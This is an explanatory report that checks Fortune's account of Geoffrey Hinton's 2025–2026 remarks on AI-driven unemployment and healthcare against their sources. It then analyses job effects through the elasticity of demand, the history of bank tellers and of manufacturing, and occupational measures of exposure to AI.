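# Geoffrey Hinton's January 2026 claims about entry-level jobs and healthcare

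## What Hinton said, and when

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist at the University of Toronto. He spent about fifty years working on artificial neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. For much of that time, few colleagues thought they would work. Today's AI grew out of that approach, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for it, according to a Scientific American profile. Journalists call him the "godfather of AI". In 2023, at 75, he left Google after ten years there, and has since become one of the best-known people warning about AI.

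His main warning is about AI systems escaping human control, but he sees unemployment as a nearer worry. On the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in June 2025, he called joblessness "a fairly urgent short term threat to human happiness", according to The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025), an unofficial transcript. He speaks as an expert on what AI programs can do, not as an economist. He often puts the risk that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, which he describes as a gut estimate, but his reported remarks on unemployment include no such estimate.

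On 12 January 2026 the American business magazine Fortune published *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment*, by its weekend editor, Jason Ma (2026). The article reported that Hinton expects AI to cause mass unemployment and to take over jobs made up of mundane tasks, and that he considers healthcare the one industry that will be safe. It is an update of an earlier article, not a new interview. A note at the foot of the page dates the earlier version to 6 September 2025, and Ma (2025) has the same title and nearly the same wording. For January, Ma added dates to the quotations and dropped the words "for now" from the sentence saying that layoffs had not spiked. He also put the description of a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York into the past tense, but kept the forecast that layoffs would rise "in the coming months". The update contains no new figures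 on employment.

The article's quotes from Hinton about jobs come from the June podcast and a September 2025 interview with the Financial Times. Some of the wording around them comes from *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says this sector will be safe* (Burleigh, 2025), which Fortune published the day after the podcast.

| Statement in the January article | Whose words | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| AI will create "massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits" | Hinton's | Financial Times, September 2025 |
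| AI is shrinking opportunities, "especially at the entry level" | Ma's | Fortune, 6 September 2025 |
| AI will take over jobs that perform mundane tasks | Burleigh's paraphrase of Hinton | Fortune, 17 June 2025 |
| Healthcare is "the one industry that will be safe" | Fortune's, after Burleigh | Fortune, 17 June 2025 |
| With faster doctors, "five times as much health care for the same price" | Hinton's | *The Diary of a CEO*, 16 June 2025 |
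| "We don't know what is going to happen" | Hinton's | Financial Times, September 2025 |

### Mass unemployment and mundane work

In the Financial Times interview, Hinton blamed the unemployment he expects on employers and "the capitalist system", and said the technology was not at fault. He said rich people will use AI to replace workers, which will make a few people much richer and most people poorer. His prediction is partly about what companies will choose to do with AI. He also dismissed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone that Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed, because it "won't deal with human dignity", though in June he had called it "a good start" that would stop people starving.

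Hinton explained his reasoning in the podcast. He began with the usual counterexample, that many bank tellers kept their jobs and did more interesting work after banks installed cash machines. He thinks AI will be more like the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which ended the job of digging ditches by hand. "For mundane intellectual labor, AI is just going to replace everybody", he said, according to The Singju Post's transcript. By mundane intellectual labour he means routine office work, such as answering letters. He then softened the claim, saying it may well take the form of fewer people with AI assistants, each doing what ten people used to do. In that case, an occupation could shrink to a tenth of its staff without disappearing.

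Hinton responded to the argument that new technology creates new jobs by saying that an AI able to do all mundane intellectual labour could also do most of the new jobs, and that a person would have to be "very skilled" to have a job it could not do. He named two occupations as especially exposed, saying that paralegals are "not going to be needed for very long" and that anyone who works in a call centre has reason to be terrified.

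Hinton seems confident about the direction of employment but much less so about everything else, including the timing. His prediction opens with the words "What's actually going to happen is", yet well down the page Ma also quoted him from the Financial Times interview as saying that "people who tell you what is going to happen are just being silly". In the article, that remark follows comments on bioweapons and AI's possible benefits, so he may have had the whole course of AI in mind. His answers on the podcast support that reading. He said he did not know whether humanity will keep control of AI, but when the host, Steven Bartlett, asked whether huge job displacement was more likely than not, he answered that it was "definitely more probable than not".

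### Healthcare as an example

Bartlett put to Hinton the saying that AI won't take your job, but a human using AI will. Hinton agreed, and said that for many jobs this would mean far fewer people. He contrasted these with healthcare: "In other jobs, like in healthcare, they're much more elastic." Economists call demand elastic when people buy a lot more of something as it gets cheaper. Hinton argued that if AI makes doctors several times as productive, people will get more care, since there is "almost no limit to how much healthcare people can absorb". In the transcript, his remarks on healthcare do not include the words "one industry" or "safe".

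Hinton used healthcare as an example of a class of jobs in which AI makes each worker faster but more work gets done, so nobody loses their job. He expects the class to be small. "But most jobs, I think, are not like that", he went on. Burleigh quoted that sentence without the "I think", and Ma left it out of both his versions. Hinton also didn't exempt everyone who works for a hospital or clinic. His example of office work that needs far fewer people was his niece's job, answering letters of complaint to a health service.

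He also said that plumbing was a good choice for a young person because AI will take a long time to match people at physical manipulation, and he repeated the advice at the end of the conversation. This differs from his argument about doctors, who he thinks will keep their jobs because demand for healthcare is elastic, even though AI will do a good deal of their work. Burleigh added reasons that were not Hinton's, citing the consulting firm McKinsey for the point that AI cannot sterilise surgical equipment or give care at home, and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, for the view that patients would not want a robot nurse.

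Fortune quotes Hinton as saying that patients always want more healthcare "if there's no cost to it". In the transcript, he says that they always want more and then, in a separate sentence, that there is no cost to it. The "if" matters because it makes the claim conditional on who pays. Only the recording can settle which version is right. The transcript has other faults, such as attributing to Hinton part of a clip in which Elon Musk gives career advice.

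Hinton thinks none of these exemptions is permanent. Bartlett asked him what would remain once machines had replaced first muscle and then intelligence. Hinton said that some kinds of creativity might remain for a while, but that with superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at almost everything, "nothing remains". He guessed that superintelligence was ten to twenty years away, but said it might take fifty.

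### The remark about graduates

Hinton came closest to a claim about entry-level jobs near the end of the podcast. When Bartlett asked for a time frame for mass displacement, Hinton replied that it was already beginning. He mentioned an article in The Atlantic reporting that new graduates were struggling to find work, and added that "part of that may be" employers' use of AI for jobs the graduates would otherwise have gotten. The observation was second-hand, and he hedged it twice.

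IBTimes UK later dropped Hinton's hedges in *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Says These Entry-Level Jobs Will Be First*, reporting that Hinton attributes the graduates' trouble "directly" to companies that replace junior staff with software. The same report altered his remark on inequality. In the transcript, the company that supplies the AI and the company that uses it both end up better off at the expense of the workers they replace. IBTimes UK reported that the supplier ends up better off than the user.

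Ma's sentence on entry-level jobs, by contrast, is the reporter's own summary of the evidence, not a claim attributed to Hinton. Because it appears between a quotation from Hinton and the New York Fed survey, readers could easily mistake it for a prediction by Hinton that entry-level jobs will disappear.

### From October 2025 to October 2026

Hinton discussed jobs several times around the date of the January article, usually in connection with technology companies' spending. In an interview with Bloomberg in the autumn of 2025, he said that the big companies were betting on "massive job replacement by AI" because that is where the big money will be. Fortune (2025) reported that when asked whether the investments could pay off without destroying jobs, he answered, "I believe that it can't." He was inferring this from the companies' motives, which supports the idea that they intend to sell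 replacements for workers but leaves open whether the product will work well enough for customers to buy it on that scale.

In November 2025 he discussed the subject with Senator Bernie Sanders at Georgetown University. Fore (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right*, quoted him as saying that massive unemployment seems "very likely to a large number of people", which is more guarded than the wording in the Financial Times. He granted that AI will create new jobs, but nowhere near as many as it removes. He also compared forecasting to driving in fog, saying that we can see clearly for a year or two, but that ten years out "we have no idea what's going to happen". Fore's article is dated 16 August 2026 but, like the January one, is a reissue of an earlier story, this one from 4 December 2025.

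Two weeks before the January article, on 28 December 2025, Hinton appeared on CNN's *State of the Union* (2025). He told the presenter, Jake Tapper, that in 2026 AI would have "the capabilities to replace many, many jobs", and that it could already replace those in call centres. *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get even better* (Ma, 2025) reported that Hinton also said the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. Within a few years, he said, it would therefore manage software projects that take a month of human labour, and such projects would need very few people. He did not say whether employers would use AI's new capabilities in 2026, or how many people would lose work as a result.

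Hinton's only new interview from January was with the BBC programme Newsnight. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a 20 January summary on an independent website, reports that he repeated the point about investment in stronger terms. He said companies are spending around a trillion dollars on data centres and chips and cannot earn that back from subscriptions, so "they have to replace jobs to make that money back". He added that the companies had not thought through what happens when a very large number of workers, who are also customers, lose their jobs. The summary mentions medicine only in relation to scans, about which he admitted that an old forecast of his had been too early by a factor of two or three.

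Hinton's most recent long interview on the subject was with Nayeema Raza, on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*, on 6 October 2026. Three days later, the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu published a detailed account, *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026), whose title translates as "The latest warning from 'AI godfather' Hinton". He still named plumbing as the work AI is least likely to take, with a horizon of about ten years, and joked that AI would learn to host a podcast first. He offered no list of safe occupations. In his view, top-level creativity, complicated physical work and some jobs that depend on real human contact are harder to automate at present, but those boundaries are moving too.

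In Huxiu's account, Hinton does not call healthcare a safe industry. If anything, his remarks about medicine suggest the opposite. He said people should not count on empathy as a lasting human advantage, because in some medical tests users found an AI doctor's answers more patient and empathetic than those of human doctors. His June 2025 argument never relied on empathy, so these remarks do not retract it, but they do undercut the reason Hassabis gave, which Fortune had printed alongside Hinton's.

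Huxiu's account also includes a passage about where the next generation of senior staff will come from if AI takes over the basic coding, data preparation and first drafts that beginners learn on. This reads as the author's commentary rather than Hinton's. Hinton himself told an anecdote about returning to a thirty-year-old research idea of his with GPT, OpenAI's model, which suggested experiments, ran them and returned results within minutes. He said it was like having a very clever graduate student, except that a student would have needed a week for each round.

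### Three terms, and two claims to test

An entry-level job is one open to people with little or no experience in the occupation. Hinton's category, mundane intellectual labour, only partly overlaps with Fortune's, the entry level. A newly qualified nurse holds an entry-level job, but much of the work is not mundane, and a paralegal may have done routine work for twenty years. Figures on young workers are more directly relevant to Fortune's category.

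AI exposure is a score for how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. It does not measure job loss. Clerks who answer letters and doctors who write notes and read test results could both score high, but Hinton expects the number of clerks to shrink and the number of doctors to hold steady. If he is right, occupations with high scores should see some effect, but its direction depends on demand.

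The unemployment rate is the number of jobless people looking for work divided by the number of people who have a job or are looking for one. Suppose 60 people in a village have jobs and 3 are looking, so the rate is 3 out of 63, or 4.8 per cent. If one of the three gives up looking and goes back to university, the rate drops to 2 out of 62, or 3.2 per cent, although nobody has found work. The rate can therefore leave out people who stopped looking because jobs were scarce.

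In these terms, Hinton's claim about unemployment contains two predictions. The first is that as firms put AI to work, employment in occupations that consist mainly of mundane intellectual labour will fall compared with employment elsewhere. It is wrong if call centres and law firms use AI heavily and still employ as many clerks and paralegals as before. The second is that the people affected will not find other work, so the unemployment rate will climb well above what an ordinary downturn would produce. If displaced clerks move into other jobs, the first prediction could be true and the second false. Hinton has never said how high unemployment would have to be to count as "massive". (The figure of 25 per cent for recent graduates, which Fore quotes in the same article, comes from Senator Mark Warner.) Hinton thought in June 2025 that displacement was already beginning, and he claims to see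 clearly for a year or two, so data up to the end of 2026 are a fair test of whether displacement has begun, but they can't yet settle whether mass unemployment will follow.

Hinton's version of the healthcare claim is that where AI lets health workers do more in the same time, the amount of care grows at least as fast, so the number of jobs does not fall. Growth in health employment is not enough to confirm this, because an ageing population could cause it even if AI changed little about the work. A better test would be a health occupation in which AI has clearly raised each worker's output. If employers need fewer people in that occupation afterwards, Hinton's argument fails for it. Fortune's version, that healthcare is the only safe industry, is much easier to refute, because a single other industry that adopts AI and keeps its workers would disprove it.

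## How faster work changes the number of jobs

Hinton's claims about unemployment and healthcare rest on the same reasoning, which he gave in a single answer on *The Diary of a CEO*. According to The Singju Post's transcript, his niece used to spend 25 minutes reading a letter of complaint to a health service, thinking about it and writing a reply. Now she scans the letter into a chatbot and checks the reply it writes, which takes five minutes. She can do the work of five people, so the service needs a fifth as many. But he thinks that if doctors became five times as efficient, they would provide five times as much care and nobody would lose a job.

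The speed-up is the same in both examples. What differs is how much more of the work people want once it costs less.

### The rule

Economists measure that response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. James Bessen, who studies technology and work at Boston University School of Law, used it in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019) to work out when technology adds jobs to an industry and when it removes them.

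The derivation is short. Suppose a worker earns a fixed wage, and a new tool lets each worker produce A times as much in an hour. The labour in each unit then costs 1/A of what it did. If labour is the only cost, and competition forces firms to pass on the saving, the price also falls to 1/A. With a constant elasticity e, customers buy A^e times as much. But each worker now makes A times as much, so the number of workers changes by A^e divided by A:

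jobs after ÷ jobs before = A^(e − 1)

When e is above 1, faster work means more jobs. When e is below 1, it means fewer. For a fivefold speed-up, which cuts the price to 20 per cent, the results are:

| Elasticity (e) | Quantity bought, compared with before | Jobs, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | 20% |
| 0.2 | 1.4 times | 28% |
| 1 | 5 times | 100% |
| 1.5 | 11.2 times | 224% |

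Complaint letters belong in the top row. Their number depends on how many patients feel badly treated, and answering them faster doesn't produce more of them. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, from the economics newsletter aleximas, gives a similar example from a factory. Ten workers each make one calculator a day, then learn to make ten each. If customers still want about ten calculators a day, nine of the workers are no longer needed.

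Hinton's healthcare example belongs in the row for 1. "Five times as much healthcare for the same price" means that total spending stays the same while the amount of care rises fivefold, so each unit of care costs a fifth of what it did. That is an elasticity of exactly 1, the lowest at which every doctor keeps a job. At 0.2, which is in the range economists have measured for medical care, the same speed-up would leave work for 28 of every 100 doctors.

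Hinton's expertise bears on only one of the two numbers in the formula, A, which determines how much employment changes. His forecasts that AI will manage longer and longer tasks are forecasts of A. Whether employment rises or falls depends on e, which depends on what customers want. Bessen argues that faster progress creates jobs faster where demand is elastic and people still do part of the work, contrary to the common view that it must destroy more jobs.

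### When labour is only part of the cost

Few services consist of labour alone. A hospital also pays for drugs, buildings, equipment and other staff, and faster doctors don't make those cheaper. Suppose doctors account for 20 per cent of the cost of care (an illustrative figure) and become five times as fast. For every 100 previously spent, the cost of doctors falls from 20 to 4 and other costs stay at 80, so the price falls only to 84 per cent of its old level. With an elasticity of 1, patients get 1/0.84, or 1.19, times as much care. Since each doctor does five times as much, providing that care takes 1.19/5, or about 24 per cent, of the original number of doctors.

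Doctors could therefore lose jobs even if Hinton is right about the elasticity of demand. If s is the share of the cost that goes on the workers who speed up, A is how many times faster they work, and e is the elasticity, the number of their jobs is multiplied by (1 − s + s/A)^(−e) ÷ A. If doctors account for 20 per cent of the cost and work five times as fast, the elasticity would have to be about 9 to keep them all employed. Bessen's highest estimate for any industry he studied was 6.77, for cars in 1910.

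The health industry need not shrink in this example, because the nurses and porters haven't become any faster and 19 per cent more care takes roughly 19 per cent more of them. An industry can grow while one of its occupations loses three-quarters of its jobs, so a job in what Fortune calls a "safe" industry isn't necessarily safe. If AI made everyone in the hospital and at its suppliers five times as fast, the simpler formula would apply again.

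The niece's job is an extreme case because a health service spends so little on complaint letters that answering them faster hardly affects the price of care. If letters made up 1 per cent of its costs, a fivefold speed-up would lower the price by 0.8 per cent, and even with an elasticity of 1 the service would still need only about 20 per cent of its letter-writers. People may want much more healthcare, but that would do little to protect her job.

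### What the formula leaves out

Bessen's rule assumes that competition lowers prices along with costs, so its largest omission for Hinton's claims is profit. Hinton expects AI to bring "a huge rise in profits", and a company that keeps its savings as profit doesn't lower its prices. Its customers then have no reason to buy more, so a fivefold speed-up leaves a fifth of the jobs, even if lower prices would have greatly increased demand. The profit forecast therefore supports his pessimism about office work, but it is hard to reconcile with his optimism about doctors unless hospitals and insurers behave differently from other businesses.

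Patients on a waiting list already want care at the current price, so faster doctors can treat more of them without a price cut, and all the doctors stay busy until the list is gone. After that, the number of doctors depends on how much care a government or an insurer will pay for. Hinton's remark that patients face "no cost" fits this situation better than it fits the formula, in which demand grows only because the price falls.

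People also buy more as they get richer or as quality improves, even if prices stay the same. A health service might use the time it saves to investigate complaints properly, and so keep more of its staff than the formula predicts. The formula also covers only work that existed before the new tool arrived, so it leaves out any tasks the tool creates.

### Bank tellers

Hinton raised the standard case against his own view, which is that bank tellers kept their jobs after banks installed cash machines. The number of American tellers rose from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, according to a research brief by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's group on the digital economy (MIT IDE, 2016), though tellers became a smaller share of the workforce.

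Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, gave two reasons for the national increase in teller jobs. First, cash machines made branches cheaper to run by reducing the tellers in the average urban branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Banks competing for customers responded by opening more branches, and the number in urban areas rose by 43 per cent. Second, the tellers' remaining work became more valuable, because a teller who knew the customers, especially small businesses, could sell them other financial services. The new branches did not quite make up for the smaller number of tellers in each. Urban branches ended up with 93 per cent of their original number of tellers (13/20 × 1.43), so the national increase must have come from other places or other years.

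After that, teller jobs fell. Adam Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, dates the start of the decline to around 2010, when mobile banking began to make branch visits unnecessary. The share of customers who called branches their main way of banking fell from 36 per cent in 2007 to 9 per cent in 2025. Schickling also attributes the decline partly to a 2000 law that gave electronic signatures the same legal force as handwritten ones. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational guide *Tellers* reports 339,200 teller jobs in 2025, almost 40 per cent fewer than in 2010, and projects a further fall of 13 per cent by 2035.

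The Bureau expects banks to need fewer tellers partly because newer cash machines, which can issue debit cards and detect forged notes, will make tellers more productive. Similar productivity gains helped banks open branches in the 1990s, but they now reduce teller jobs because fewer customers want a branch.

Hinton could have cited the tellers as partial support for his prediction about office workers, but he treated them as an exception he had to explain away. Teller jobs later fell, as he predicts office jobs will, though mostly because customers switched to a phone app and not because tellers worked faster.

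Schickling finds the history reassuring. He thinks AI is still in its "ATM phase", in which it takes over tasks but leaves the structure of work largely intact, and that heavier job losses would require companies to reorganise their business around it. The essayist David Oks is less reassured. "It is paradigm replacement, not task automation, that actually displaces workers," he wrote, in a passage that Fortune (2026) quoted. The two men largely agree about what happened to tellers, but that history can't tell them how soon companies will reorganise around AI. It may take less than thirty years, because AI can help companies install it.

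### Cloth, steel and cars

Bessen found the same rise and fall, on a larger scale, in American manufacturing. Over the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, partly because the population grew and became richer, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour. The power loom removed 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, but the number of factory weavers still rose. Mills making broadwoven fabric employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. In steel, the number fell from over 500,000 to 100,000 in the same period. Imports explain some of the loss, particularly since the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of it to technology and changing demand.

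Bessen explains that people value some uses of a product more than others. When cloth is expensive, a family buys one set of clothes each and goes without curtains. When the price falls, people also buy cloth for uses that had been slightly too expensive, and sales jump. Once the family has enough clothes and curtains, a further price cut hardly increases sales. The elasticity therefore starts high and falls as the product gets cheaper. Bessen fitted this model to long runs of data and got the following estimates, which he calls very rough.

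| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

With cotton's 1810 elasticity of demand, a fivefold speed-up would multiply jobs by about six. With the 1995 elasticity, it would leave 21 per cent of the original jobs. The first figure is too high, because the elasticity would drop as the price fell, but the speed-up would still add jobs in the first case and cut them in the second.

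Healthcare could follow the same pattern. Hinton sees almost no limit to the demand for it, but a mill owner in 1810 might have said the same about cloth. Bessen gives health as an example of a service for which demand may be highly elastic today. He warns that if AI quickly makes such services cheap, demand will become less elastic and employment could fall. This is one reason he limited his 2019 argument to the next ten or twenty years.

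Bessen's model leaves out close substitutes and the business cycle, and it predicts too many jobs in textiles after 1995 and in steel after 1982, when imports took part of the market. Bessen also says the markets AI enters may not resemble those for cloth, steel and cars. Even so, the model fits more than a century of employment in three industries with one simple assumption about customers, and it explains why neither "machines destroy jobs" nor "machines create jobs" is always right.

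### What new jobs would be left?

An industry can shed workers without causing unemployment. When demand is inelastic, customers spend less on a product as its price falls, and they can spend the savings on other things. In the past, making those things usually required more workers. Hinton doubts that it will this time, and asked Bartlett, "what new jobs is it going to create?" Cash machines could count notes but couldn't sell loans, so tellers could move into that work, whereas an AI system might be able to do both. Hinton was more cautious in the autumn, when he told Bloomberg that it was not clear to him that AI would create jobs as earlier technologies had (Ma, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments*).

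Economists usually answer with the historical record. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, notes that 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940, though it adds that AI may greatly speed up change. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports that 18 per cent of American workers between 2011 and 2023 held jobs introduced since 1970. That figure accompanies research by the economist David Autor and three colleagues. Their earlier paper, *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), linked eight decades of new job titles to census records and patents to study where new work comes from and whether it makes up for the work that automation removes.

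These figures show that people have kept creating new work for others, but not that the workers who lost the old jobs got the new ones. The Stone Center attributes the higher pay of new work to the novel and scarce expertise it requires, which puts the economists closer than one might expect to Hinton's remark about having to be "very skilled". A clerk who has spent ten years answering letters might not qualify for any of the new jobs. Bessen had a similar worry in 2015. He thought technology was moving workers into different jobs, not removing the need for them, but noted that factory wages stagnated for decades in the Industrial Revolution, until technical skills and training became standard.

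Another reply is that AI takes over tasks, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) quotes the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu making this argument. It also cites Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, who predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. The best evidence for the reply comes from Bessen, who traced what had happened by 2010 to the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census. Most still existed in some form. Others had disappeared because customers no longer wanted the service, as with boarding-house keepers, or because a newer technology had made it obsolete, as with telegraph operators. He could attribute only one disappearance largely to automation, that of the elevator operator.

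When AI takes over part of a job, the rest can even become more valuable. The aleximas essay explains this with a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which a worker's output is the product of the quality of each task, so one badly done task can ruin the whole output. For example, a worker might split the day evenly between two tasks. If AI does one of them as well as the worker did, the worker can spend the whole day on the other and do it twice as well, which doubles output. In this model, output rises even if AI is only a little more than half as good as the worker at its task. The worker is then worth more to the employer, but whether the employer wants as many such workers still depends on demand.

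The same essay argues that jobs made up of few tasks are at greater risk. An employer can save a whole salary by automating a job's last remaining task, but only part of one by automating one task out of twenty. As Hinton describes it, his niece's job has very few tasks. A reader commenting below the essay concludes that workers in complicated jobs could become more valuable with each task AI takes over, until it can do the last one and the whole job disappears at once.

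The strength of the historical reply depends on whether AI will keep leaving some work for people. Bessen expected it would, because the AI he knew did some tasks well but, in his words, "fails miserably" at others. He also noted that jobs for paralegals, which Hinton now expects to disappear, had grown alongside the use of software for searching legal documents. But Bessen was writing before chatbots could draft a usable letter, and some of the limits he relied on have changed. In 2015 he said computers would not acquire a bedside manner soon. The tests of AI doctors that Hinton cited in October 2026 cast doubt on that.

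Some economists now take the possibility of full replacement seriously. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) consider futures ranging from gradual automation to one in which human labour is obsolete, and say it is very difficult to know which occupations will do well. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* argues more hopefully that workers could end up better off if AI is far better than people at the jobs it takes, because prices would fall and the work that still limited production would matter more. This argument depends on some of the remaining work needing people.

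Hinton's question is hardest to answer where AI replaces people completely. Bessen accepts that demand no longer affects employment in that case, because nobody is hiring people to meet it. Doctors would then be no safer than clerks, however much healthcare patients wanted.

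## Which work AI takes over first

Hinton's word "mundane" and Fortune's "entry level" don't reliably describe the work AI can do. Dishwashing is mundane and open to beginners, but no chatbot can do it. AI can increasingly do some work that experienced programmers do, even though that work is neither mundane nor entry-level. Researchers therefore rate the individual tasks that make up each occupation.

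### How researchers score an occupation

Much of this research uses ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), three of whose four authors worked at OpenAI. The paper uses O*NET, an American database that lists 19,265 tasks across about a thousand occupations. It rates each task by whether a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could at least halve the time a person needs without making the result worse. A task scores 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. Both people and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rated the tasks. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, with core tasks counting twice as much as supplementary ones.

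On this measure, 19 per cent of American workers were in occupations with more than half of their tasks exposed. By the human raters' assessments, the share was only 3 per cent without the extra software and up to 49 per cent with all of it.

A rating of 1 means that AI could make that task at least twice as fast, so A in the formula for jobs could be at least 2. But if only half of a worker's time goes on tasks that AI makes twice as fast, the whole job still takes 75 per cent of the time it took before.

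The ratings are also rough. The raters knew a lot about language models but not about most of the occupations, and their ratings matched GPT-4's only about two-thirds of the time. Barbers came out with fairly high exposure because the method doesn't weight tasks by their importance to the job, beyond separating core tasks from supplementary ones. A deeper problem, which Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge, is that a list of tasks may leave out skills that people need to do a job well but that nobody writes down.

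People don't necessarily use AI for the tasks it could speed up. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, March 2026) introduces a measure that accounts for this, called observed exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory work at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Their measure starts from the 2023 ratings and keeps only the tasks for which Claude had enough work-related use in Anthropic's data from August and November 2025. A task gets full weight if people use Claude to do it in a worker's place (automation) and half weight if they use Claude to help the worker do it (complementary use). An occupation's score weights each task by the share of working time it takes up.

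Here is how the two scores would work out for an imaginary clerk who handles complaints for a health service. The tasks and numbers are invented, and both scores are based on shares of time.

| Task | Share of time | Feasibility rating | Use of AI at work | Adds to feasible exposure | Adds to observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting replies | 40% | 1 | Automation | 40 | 40 |
| Summarising case files | 20% | 1 | Complementary | 20 | 10 |
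| Checking claims against patient records | 20% | 0.5 | Too little to count | 10 | 0 |
| Meeting complainants in person | 20% | 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Whole job | 100% | | | 70% | 50% |

The gap between the two scores is much wider for most real occupations. According to the 2023 ratings, language models could speed up 94 per cent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations and 90 per cent in office and administrative work. Observed exposure in computer and mathematical occupations is only 33 per cent. Anthropic attributes the gap to legal limits, missing software and the need for a person to check the result. For example, the raters gave the top score to authorising drug refills and sending prescriptions to pharmacies, but Anthropic had never seen Claude used for this task.

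Unused capability explains only part of the difference between 94 and 33. Complementary use counts half, so if programmers used Claude as an assistant for every task, their observed exposure would still be only 50 per cent. The data also leave out other companies' AI. Programmers use Claude a lot, so the measure probably overstates their exposure compared with, say, accountants who use a rival product. Massenkoff and McCrory made many judgement calls, such as how much use is enough to count, but they report that other reasonable choices put occupations in almost the same order.

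### Who is exposed

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 74.5 per cent. Customer service representatives follow at 70.1 per cent and data entry workers at 67.1 per cent, according to the table reproduced in The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*. Customer service and data entry are good examples of mundane intellectual labour, and Hinton named call centres himself. Programming fits that description only if it covers all desk work.

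Thirty per cent of American workers have an observed exposure of zero, because their tasks hardly appear in the data. They include cooks, dishwashers, bartenders, lifeguards and dressing-room attendants. Many people start out in these jobs, and a beginner can learn several of them in days. A large part of what people usually call entry-level work is therefore among the least exposed to AI.

Eloundou and colleagues had found the same pattern in feasible exposure. O*NET sorts occupations into five groups by how much preparation they require, from about three months or less in the lowest to four years or more in the highest. The share of workers in occupations with more than half of their tasks exposed was zero in the lowest group, 6, 11 and 34.5 per cent in the next three, and 26 per cent in the highest.

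Massenkoff and McCrory compared the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with the 30 per cent who have no exposure, using survey data from the months before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The exposed workers were older and more often women, and they earned 47 per cent more on average. About 17 per cent of them had a graduate degree, against 4.5 per cent of the unexposed. If exposure led directly to job losses, the typical person to lose a job would be a well-paid professional in mid-career rather than a school-leaver. Massenkoff and McCrory have so far found no clear rise in unemployment among exposed workers of any age, but they did find hints of slower hiring of the young.

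The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects only a small effect. For every 10 percentage points of observed exposure, it projects 0.6 points less job growth between 2024 and 2034. At that rate, job growth would be about 4.5 points lower for programmers than for dishwashers over the ten years. Massenkoff and McCrory treat this pattern as mild support for their exposure measure, but they note that the Bureau's past forecasts for occupations did little better than extending existing trends.

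### Work that follows rules

These results reverse much of what economists had learned from earlier computers. A conventional program can do a task only if a programmer can write down the rules for it, so it can calculate a payroll but can't write a tactful reply to an angry patient. In the decades before language models, research on routine-biased technological change therefore found that computers and machines mainly displaced people who did routine tasks, and that those workers' pay fell behind.

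A language model learns from examples, so nobody has to write down the rules. Eloundou and colleagues found that exposure was highest in occupations that need writing and programming, and that it tended to be lower where routine manual work or robots were common. This pattern isn't entirely new, since older measures of exposure to technology, together with wages, account for 60 to 72 per cent of the variation in their measure. But in Hinton's terms, whether work is "intellectual" is now a better guide to its exposure than whether it is "mundane". A job that consists of reading and writing on a screen is likely to be exposed even if it isn't dull, while dull manual work is likely not to be.

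### Codified and tacit knowledge

An exposure score is the same for everyone in an occupation, so it can't show whether a trainee or a veteran would be easier to replace. The argument that trainees are more at risk depends on the distinction between codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach, and tacit knowledge, which comes from doing a job and is hard to put into words. Ide (2025) points out in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* that most work needs both, because applying written instructions to a messy case takes tacit knowledge. For example, a new law graduate knows the rules of contract, but a partner of twenty years also knows which clause a particular client will fight over.

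Language models learn mostly from written text, so they have much more codified knowledge, which is written down, than tacit knowledge, which comes from experience. A Stanford University team offered this as one reason why payroll records showed employment in exposed occupations falling among the youngest workers but not among older ones. Davis extended the argument in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in February 2026. Looking up the relevant law is the most expert work a law graduate can do for a law firm, but for a partner it is a chore that takes time away from more valuable work. An AI that can do it therefore competes with the graduate and helps the partner, although both have the same occupation and exposure score.

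If that is right, exposure should help wages most in occupations where experience matters most. Davis tested this with data on 205 occupations. For each, he measured the experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers out-earn beginners. The median was 40 per cent. It was below 10 per cent for fast-food cooks, ticket agents and dry cleaners, and above 100 per cent for lawyers, insurance underwriters and credit analysts. The more exposed occupations tended to have higher premiums.

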